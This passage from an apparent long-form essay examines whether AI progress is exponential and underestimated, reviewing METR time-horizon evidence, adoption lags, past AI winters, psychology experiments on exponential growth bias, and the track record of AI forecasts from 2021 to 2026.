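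The public also can't try everything that companies have built. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Including unreleased models also changes the measured rate of progress at Anthropic. The company had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR estimated 1.9 times. Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to its inclusion of models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

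A delay in releasing models doesn't by itself hide growth. If every company waited six months, the public would see the same curve six months late. Growth looks too slow only if the delay is getting longer or the best models never come out. Outsiders can't easily check whether that is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

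### The lag between capability and use

Better models can also take years to change what an economy produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

A gap of that size can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77% as long, and a team can release 30% more. The downloads are harder to explain this way. They suggest that there was no demand for much of the extra software, a problem faster coding can't fix.

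*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts long lags between advances in AI and their economic effects. It distinguishes advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and from the slow changes in how people and institutions work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. On this view, rapid progress on benchmarks and a slow economic effect are not evidence against each other.

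*The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, by Hanania, takes a cruder position under the same name, that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators. These indicators are a good guide to economic effects, but they show whether capability is still growing only after the lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Spending has grown faster than their account might suggest. Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue measures what customers pay, which can exceed the value they get. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. TechRadar cautions in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that the accompanying rise in research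 activity doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

Use of AI can also jump without a jump in capability. An assistant that fails too often takes more time to check than it saves, so people ignore it until it becomes reliable enough, and then many adopt it at once. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) recall in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that they announced an "inflection point" for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of that year. Yet Todd finds that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was only slightly above METR's trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it at 80%.

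### What a real stall looked like

AI research really has stalled before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government's research council that methods which worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search exploded. Britain cut most of its funding for the field. A second "AI winter" began in the late 1980s, after companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987.

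Chess programs kept improving through both AI winters, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But the attempt to build general systems stalled, and so did its funding. For years, researchers couldn't get their methods to work on larger problems.

The recent record is nearly the opposite of an AI winter, since AI can handle increasingly large problems. Investment also kept rising through the flat months of 2023 and 2024, and a new training method arrived within a year and a half of GPT-4. In a modern winter, scores on hard tests with plenty of room for improvement would stay flat for years across several companies that were still spending heavily.

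In June 2024, however, no one could have predicted from the best ECI scores alone whether the flat stretch would last another three months or another ten years. People now remember it as the pause before reasoning models because it ended. The AI winters were pauses too, and someone who expected progress to speed up in 1974 or 1988 because little was happening would have waited a very long time.

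## How do people misjudge exponential growth in experiments?

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on what psychologists now call exponential growth bias. They showed people an imaginary pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974, which ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of the index in 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Ninety percent of the subjects gave less than half the correct figure, and in some versions of the task two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

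A simple model described these answers well, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b in each period, people continue it as though the factor were

α·e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the yearly growth factor drops from 2.72 to 1.22, and five more years take the index from 148 to only about 400.

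In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers presented growth as duckweed spreading over a pond instead of as a row of numbers, and people still underestimated it. If duckweed doubles every day and covers the whole pond on day 30, it covers only about 3% on day 25. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski gives the example of a drop of water that doubles every minute. It would fill Wembley Stadium in 46 minutes, but after 40 minutes the stadium would be less than 2% full.

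### Loans and savings

In 2009, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied the bias in household finance, defining it as the "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They used surveys that asked American households what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off the debt all year and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. That mistake has as much to do with the shrinking debt as with compounding, so the survey tests the bias less directly than the pollution index does.

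Stango and Zinman's formula for the degree of bias is

perceived future value = PV·(1 + i)^((1 − θ)·t)

where PV is the sum today, i is the interest rate, t is the number of periods and θ is the bias. Someone with a θ of 0 compounds correctly. To someone with a θ of 0.5, 40 years of growth looks like 20. At 7% interest, savings really grow 15-fold in 40 years, but this person expects them to grow less than fourfold. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them.

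Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans, whom they paid for accuracy. Their scale runs from compounding correctly to using simple interest, which is counted only on the original sum. About a third of the sample were at the simple-interest end, and people with a stronger bias had fewer assets. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants also expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

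People who misjudge exponential growth could use a calculator or pay for advice, but only if they knew they needed help. In a laboratory study, Levy and Tasoff (2017) found that people overrated both their own answers and their ability to work out the answers with a spreadsheet. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) summarises research finding that people who consistently apply linear thinking are especially confident. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic, and found that the amount people would pay had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers.

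### Judging an epidemic

In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to guess the country's total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. Participants made this error even though they were estimating past figures that had been in the news all week, rather than predicting future ones.

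In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) paid participants extra for accurate predictions. The 334 participants, from 43 countries, saw three weekly case counts from an outbreak in an unnamed country and predicted the next two. For the later phase of the outbreak, the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000 cases, while the actual averages were 17,450 and 55,934. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant underestimated the rise to the first predicted week by 42% and the rise to the second by 46%.

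Living through exponential growth didn't seem to improve people's predictions. People in countries with at least 1,000 cases made larger errors than people in countries with fewer than 100. Banerjee and colleagues speculate that hope and public messages that the end was near may explain the difference.

*Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (Nikolov, Pape and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 900 people in seven US states and found that those with a stronger exponential growth bias did less social distancing, after allowing for income, education and attitudes to risk. The study can't show that the bias caused the behaviour.

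People are even worse at judging the effect of a change in growth rate. Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a country with 974 cases, growing by 26% a day. In 30 days it will have about a million cases, or about 13,000 if protective measures cut the growth to 9% a day. Analytik News reports that the median participant expected the measures to prevent 8,600 cases, but the true figure is almost a million.

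Part of this error comes from underestimating the million. But Schonger and Sele also asked participants to estimate the two final case counts separately. When the question gave growth rates, two-thirds of the participants they analysed gave a figure for the benefit of the measures that was smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. So they misjudged the benefit by more than their errors about each case count would explain.

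### What people seem to be doing

Different mistakes can produce nearly the same wrong answer. The table shows the factor by which a sum grows at 7% a year, and the factors two people would expect. One person compounds but halves the exponent, as in Stango and Zinman's formula with θ = 0.5. The other uses simple interest.

| Years | True growth factor | With the exponent halved | With simple interest |
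|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 15 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 224 | 15 | 6.6 |

A single prediction for 40 years ahead doesn't show whether a person expects growth to follow a line or a curve, so an experimenter needs predictions for several time spans.

Banerjee and colleagues had predictions for two successive weeks, which would contain the same number of new cases if growth were linear. In the early phase of the outbreak, the median participant predicted about twice as many new cases in the second week as in the first, while the real increase was almost six times as large. The predictions curved upward, though they were closer to a straight line than to the actual growth. Purely linear extrapolation therefore explains these errors less well than many people's errors about savings.

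Another possibility is that people recognise a curve but choose the wrong kind. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately, but when the points were noisy, they sometimes seemed to mistake an exponential for a quadratic, a curve that grows like x². Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, had argued that people extrapolate using polynomials, which are sums of powers such as x² and x³, and that this explanation fits the data better than the idea that they misjudge an exponential.

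Jones's argument also raises a doubt about the 1975 experiment. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through the five numbers shown to subjects (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and gives 4,353 for 1979, a fifth of the answer Wagenaar and Sagaria counted as correct. Many subjects answered far below even 4,353, so the error was real, but part of the measured error comes from assuming that only an exponential was correct.

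A third explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and don't adjust far enough. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 or the same product in descending order. The median estimates were 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there.

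Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, similarly found that people did considerably better with falling series than with rising ones. About a quarter of those who saw falling numbers met the statistical standard. A rising series such as population density can be restated as a falling one, land per person. The result fits anchoring, but a series that falls towards zero also leaves less room for very large errors.

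Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers (2013) found better evidence against anchoring as a general explanation. If people anchored on the last value and adjusted too little, they would always predict too little growth. But participants predicted too much growth when a series was already slowing down or had a shallow slope. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect the amount of growth typical of their surroundings. If so, people underestimate steep exponentials partly because steep growth seldom lasts.

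People might fail to notice that a process compounds at all, but they can also underestimate its growth when they know the doubling time. In their third study, Lammers and colleagues told everyone the current number of US cases and that the number was doubling every three days. One group then guessed the total 15 days ahead. The other group first made four guesses along the way, three days apart, and their final guesses were 2.7 times as high as the first group's. The first group guessed low because they hadn't carried the doubling through to the end.

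No single explanation covers all these results, and different tasks probably produce different mistakes. Savers who use simple interest ignore compounding, while people who underestimate how much a curve bends account for some of it. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, which it can't. For example, someone who uses a calculator to work out 40 years of simple interest will still get the wrong answer for a compounding account.

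### What helps

Breaking a forecast into steps is one of the better remedies, as the guesses three days apart suggest. A plain warning helped less. In their second study, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. These participants drew a more curved path and were more supportive of social distancing, but they still underestimated the growth. Because the warning included the doubling time, we can't tell which part of it worked. Wagenaar and Sagaria found in 1975 that explaining exponential growth didn't help. Lammers and colleagues suspect the results differed because people were more ready to learn during a frightening epidemic.

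Doubling times are easier to use than percentages. In the epidemic scenario, cases growing 26% a day double every 3 days, and cases growing 9% a day double about every 8. Most people can work out in their heads that 30 days allows ten doublings at the faster rate and fewer than four at the slower one. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found smaller errors when they described growth in doubling times. Asking about time helped even more. At the slower rate, the country takes about 80 days to reach a million cases instead of 30, and people estimated such delays much more accurately than the number of cases prevented.

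Charts don't reliably help people judge exponential growth. Banerjee and colleagues found that participants who saw the past weeks as plain numbers made smaller errors than those who saw a graph. Levy and Tasoff found that a simple graphical aid didn't reduce the bias, and Wagenaar and Timmers found the same for extra data points.

Logarithmic charts help with some tasks and hinder others. They reduced the error in the experiment by Ciccione and colleagues. They also helped in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, where 122 volunteers saw 20 days of cases of a made-up virus and estimated the number on day 30 much more accurately on a logarithmic scale. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* warns that either scale can mislead people when it doesn't suit the task. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people made more mistakes with a logarithmic chart when describing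 the data, but more with an ordinary chart when predicting.

Those results are compatible because people can easily extend a straight line but have trouble understanding what its far end means. Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper* reports that Banerjee and colleagues suspected that logarithmic charts in the news made the epidemic look less serious than it was. METR's chart of time horizons has the same advantage and drawback.

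Mathematical training only partly protects people from misjudging exponential growth. Ciccione and colleagues found smaller errors among people who knew more mathematics, but Schonger and Sele's participants still showed the bias even though they were highly educated and knew about it. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with a background in the formal sciences did no better than humanities graduates at first, but they learned more from a short lesson.

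The way people learn to think about numbers may be part of the difficulty. Kucharski recalls studies in which some Amazonian villagers and American kindergarteners spaced numbers by their ratios, so that 1 was as far from 2 as 4 was from 8. By second grade, American children had switched to equal steps. Kucharski advises counting doublings, which resembles the earlier way of seeing numbers.

### When the low guess is right

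An experimenter can make a series grow at a constant rate, but an epidemic's growth rate may change. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached 6.4 million 15 days later. The confirmed count in mid-April was about 650,000, so someone who had guessed a tenth of the exponential answer would have been almost exactly right.

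*COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* makes a similar complaint about Germany, where experts and politicians repeatedly warned of exponential growth. Before the lockdown began, a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation in the number of people falling ill each day, and an exponential for only 42%. This shows that people who correct for the bias can overcorrect. The warnings may still have been reasonable, because an outbreak can start exponentially and then slow as people begin to avoid each other, partly because of the warnings.

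A very small departure from exponential growth is enough to make the exponential answer badly wrong. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* simulates epidemics with a model in which growth is slightly slower than exponential:

dC/dt = r·C^p

C is the number of cases and p controls the slowing. If p is 1, growth is exponential. The simulations set r at 0.4 per day, p at 0.96 and the starting number at 1. Without the random variation, the solution is C(t) = (1 + 0.016t)^25, which gives about 217 cases after 15 days and 4,500 after 25. With p at 1, there would be 403 cases after 15 days and 22,026 after 25, so lowering p by 4% removes about four-fifths of the cases by day 25. The figure of 22,026 is e¹⁰, the same target that Wagenaar and Sagaria set for their pollution index.

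Harvey and Reimers provide the most direct evidence that people can also overestimate growth, since their participants forecast too high on series that were already slowing. Together with the underestimates of steep growth, this suggests that people's guesses are biased towards ordinary amounts of growth. Correcting every intuitive forecast upward would therefore be a mistake.

### From the laboratory to forecasting

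The people in these experiments had to estimate by intuition where a process would lead if it continued. Someone forecasting AI capability can calculate that in seconds, which removes most of the classic bias from a forecast that simply extends a trend. But the forecaster doesn't know whether the growth rate will last, and the experiments give no information about that.

Forecasters still rely on intuition when they adjust a trend. Suppose one forecaster expects METR's time horizon to double every seven months and another expects it to double every three and a half. Over ten years, their forecasts differ by a factor of about 145,000. Nobody has a good intuition for such a number, so a forecaster who chose a compromise by intuition could end up almost anywhere. If they instead forecast how long the horizon will take to grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, the first says about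 four years and the second about two. Schonger and Sele's results suggest that people will discuss the same disagreement much more sensibly when it is expressed as a difference in time.

The experiments also suggest a way to test forecasters for the bias, by asking them for both an expected doubling time and an expected level. A forecast that turns out too low isn't enough to show the bias, because the forecaster may have reasonably expected a slowdown that didn't happen. But someone who expects a quantity to double every year for ten years and also expects it to grow only 50-fold has misjudged the compounding, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If the two answers agree and the forecast is still too low, the mistake was in the expected growth rate rather than the arithmetic.

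## Have AI forecasters underestimated progress?

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Those forecasting in 2021 and 2022 expected far too little progress, forecasts for 2025 were close, and some for 2026 already look too slow. Forecasters have more often overestimated how fast jobs and public opinion would change. Few of these errors look like exponential growth bias. Forecasters who extended a trend erred mainly in their choice of growth rate and starting figure.

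### The surprise of 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that his group had released. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who competed for prize money, expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual result was 50.3%. Measured in log-odds, the score rose nearly four times as much as the forecasters had expected.

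Google published that result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. But the timing doesn't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

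The Hypermind forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They expected a score of 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which may have made them look more confident than they were. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a fourth benchmark, which tests whether image recognition still works on pictures that have been deliberately tampered with.

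A year later, forecasters had adjusted. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for the best MATH score in June 2023 was 76.3%, a little too optimistic compared with the actual 69.6%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt's own forecast also did well, with the MATH result at its 41st percentile. By the end of 2024, the best score was 94.8%, the result recorded for *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021). The original Hypermind forecast for June 2025 had been a little over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high.

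Another large test began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

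| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four surprises came from the same improvement in language models, so someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all four.

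The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was. Across all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This was an easy test for the algorithm, because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened.

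### Dates for 32 milestones

In 2016, the research project AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by June 2023. AI had reached six milestones earlier than predicted, while six others came later than predicted or had not been reached. The researchers correctly predicted that AI would write a passable high-school history essay in 2023.

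AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people, and the new answers look much worse. By June 2023, AI had reached nine milestones before their new median dates. No milestone could yet be late, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024. The better evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If their probabilities had been accurate, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

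AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus, for example, had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that people answer such questions by choosing a delay that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, whatever the year. If they did this consistently, their dates would have moved back by six years between the two surveys, but the median moved by three. So the 2016 respondents may have been partly lucky that a delay of about seven years was right for essays. The wording of questions also greatly affected the answers. In 2016, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people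 was 2061, but it was 2138 when AI Impacts asked about every occupation.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after OpenAI announced o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
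| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

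The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear miss, on Cybench. The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Between 70% and 87% of their 80% ranges for the benchmarks contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue. They were less accurate on risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", and OpenAI did.

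These forecasters weren't typical experts. AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance. So we evidently can't tell from how well people forecast the next year who has the better forecast for 2036.

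Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, took part and came third. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. An earlier analysis by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that people making older forecasts had instead underestimated benchmarks and overestimated most other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. The error on revenue in 2025 is therefore a poor basis for any general rule about forecasts of AI's economic effects.

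### What 2026 has added

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. Planned Obsolescence (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and that she now expected over 100 by December. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so it may never be clear whether this forecast was right. If the report that GPT-6 Astra can finish a working week's task holds up, the time horizon is already near the top of her original range.

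Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), with AI models doing much of the checking, and concluded that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey had not expected machines to prove theorems fit for the best journals until 2066. If the recent proofs count, as Cotra thinks they do in spirit, that date was 40 years too late.

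AI was not clearly ahead of Cotra's forecasts on practical tasks. She had given it an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party by the end of the year, including the invitations, the food and the piñata, but in August she found no clear example of it doing so. AI was nowhere near able to plan a whole wedding. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI and may exaggerate how far AI is ahead of schedule.

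Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and so had Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

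AI quickly became good even at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Nate Silver, the election forecaster, expected AI to need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test, though the margins of error overlap. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

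The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, but its questions extend to 2030 and 2040, so most can't be scored yet. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares the panel's low expectations for a hard programming benchmark with the underestimates in the institute's 2022 tournament.

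### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-known detailed forecast to have overestimated the pace of AI progress so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, or 16 months.

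The scenario's grade is 75% if each of the 15 numerical predictions counts equally, but about 65% if they are averaged by category, because seven of them concerned computation, where the scenario did well. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because they are most uncertain about how much capability a given amount of computation will produce. By Naam's measure of real research tasks at OpenAI, AI lagged much further behind the scenario, and the gap widened between June and October 2026.

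Some famous predictions have done far worse than that. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ and train them. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions as settled and only one of them, the Olympiad gold medal, as a success. Besides Hinton's, the failures include Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code that year.

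The Ledger is a small site that collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be extreme. Its pass-or-fail marking also treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. A forecaster who is always slightly too early would score zero but be more useful than one who expected the same events in 2060. A hit rate doesn't show whether the forecaster expected too much or too little. The same problem affects State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), in which the report's own team marked ten of its forecasts and found two right, five partly right and three wrong.

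### Why the forecasts missed

Cotra's forecast of the time horizon shows no sign of exponential growth bias, since the level she expected matches the growth rate she assumed. She started from about five hours, applied a little less than two doublings a year to get somewhat under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case the trend had sped up. Her arithmetic was right, but the horizon grew faster than she assumed, more than doubling in about the first two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the forecasters who explained their revenue estimates also reasoned from a growth rate, often of two or three times a year. The Cybench forecasts came closest to the bias found in laboratory studies, because some forecasters called the test hard and didn't extend the trend.

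Abrupt jumps in the trend caused the largest forecasting errors. Scores on MATH had barely moved before Minerva reached about 50%, and the earlier scores gave no reason to expect that result. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts after taking Minerva into account. Steinhardt suspects that AI experts did better in that round partly because they already knew about Minerva.

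A jump in benchmark scores can also lead forecasters to expect too much afterwards. When OpenAI announced o3, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. AI Digest's survey was open at the time, so Epoch AI could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement. The median forecast from before was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from after was about 10% above it.

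Old or mistaken starting figures caused more of the forecasting error than one might expect. AI Digest gave the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, but that total included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. If forecasters took the stale figure as current, it accounts for about half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

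The same kind of mistake made *AI 2027* look too fast. The scenario overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of that starting point after a METR study found that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down. It says the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had previously estimated for the start of the year. A comment on Second Thoughts explains that the low grade for this item therefore mostly reflects the revised estimate rather than slow growth in the speed-up. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted.

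Many of the remaining errors concern people and institutions. Some respondents expected job losses to make AI a leading public worry in 2025, but it was a very minor one. Others underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones. A forecaster could have predicted the progress of image recognition perfectly and still been wrong about AI replacing radiologists, because radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and a hospital needs regulators, insurers and patients to accept a replacement.

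### Does looking at today's AI make forecasts too low?

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks many of these misses have a common cause. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), he argues that people who start from present abilities imagine future AI as a better version of today's AI and leave out tasks that AI can't do at all yet. He expects those tasks to provide most of the economic gains.

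His examples go back more than a decade. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published an influential study of which jobs computers might take. They assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation, but neural networks soon learned tasks that nobody had written rules for. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that did not include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. A few years later, some economists described AI as cheap prediction, just before it began to generate text and pictures.

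Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add 0.7% to output over ten years. Roughly, Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share of that work that would be worth automating (23%), which gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks. He then assumed that AI would cut the cost of each task by about 15%. Erdil accepts the result for slightly better chatbots, but not for the AI that will exist ten years later. The estimate runs to 2034, so we can't yet tell whether it was wrong.

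The resolved forecasts fit Erdil's argument fairly well where answers are easy to check. He concedes that extending a trend works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. Forecasters did badly on MATH, when the best score was 7%, and quite well on SWE-bench, when it was over 50%. The change in FrontierMath forecasts after o3 also fits, although even unbiased forecasters should revise their forecasts after learning that a score has risen twelvefold. One participant in Steinhardt's contest thought that Hypermind had lowered ignorant forecasters' predictions just by plotting the current score. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing the score to some forecasters and hiding it from others.

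The argument does less well on physical and social tasks. In 2016, the AI Impacts respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, which was well beyond what AI could do at the time. Alexander found that no machine could do this in June 2023. Hinton's mistake fits Erdil's argument even less well, because he started from AI's growing ability to recognise images and his forecast was still much too fast. People who reason from AI's present abilities can evidently err in either direction, by ignoring tasks that AI can't do or by assuming that a job consists only of the part it can.

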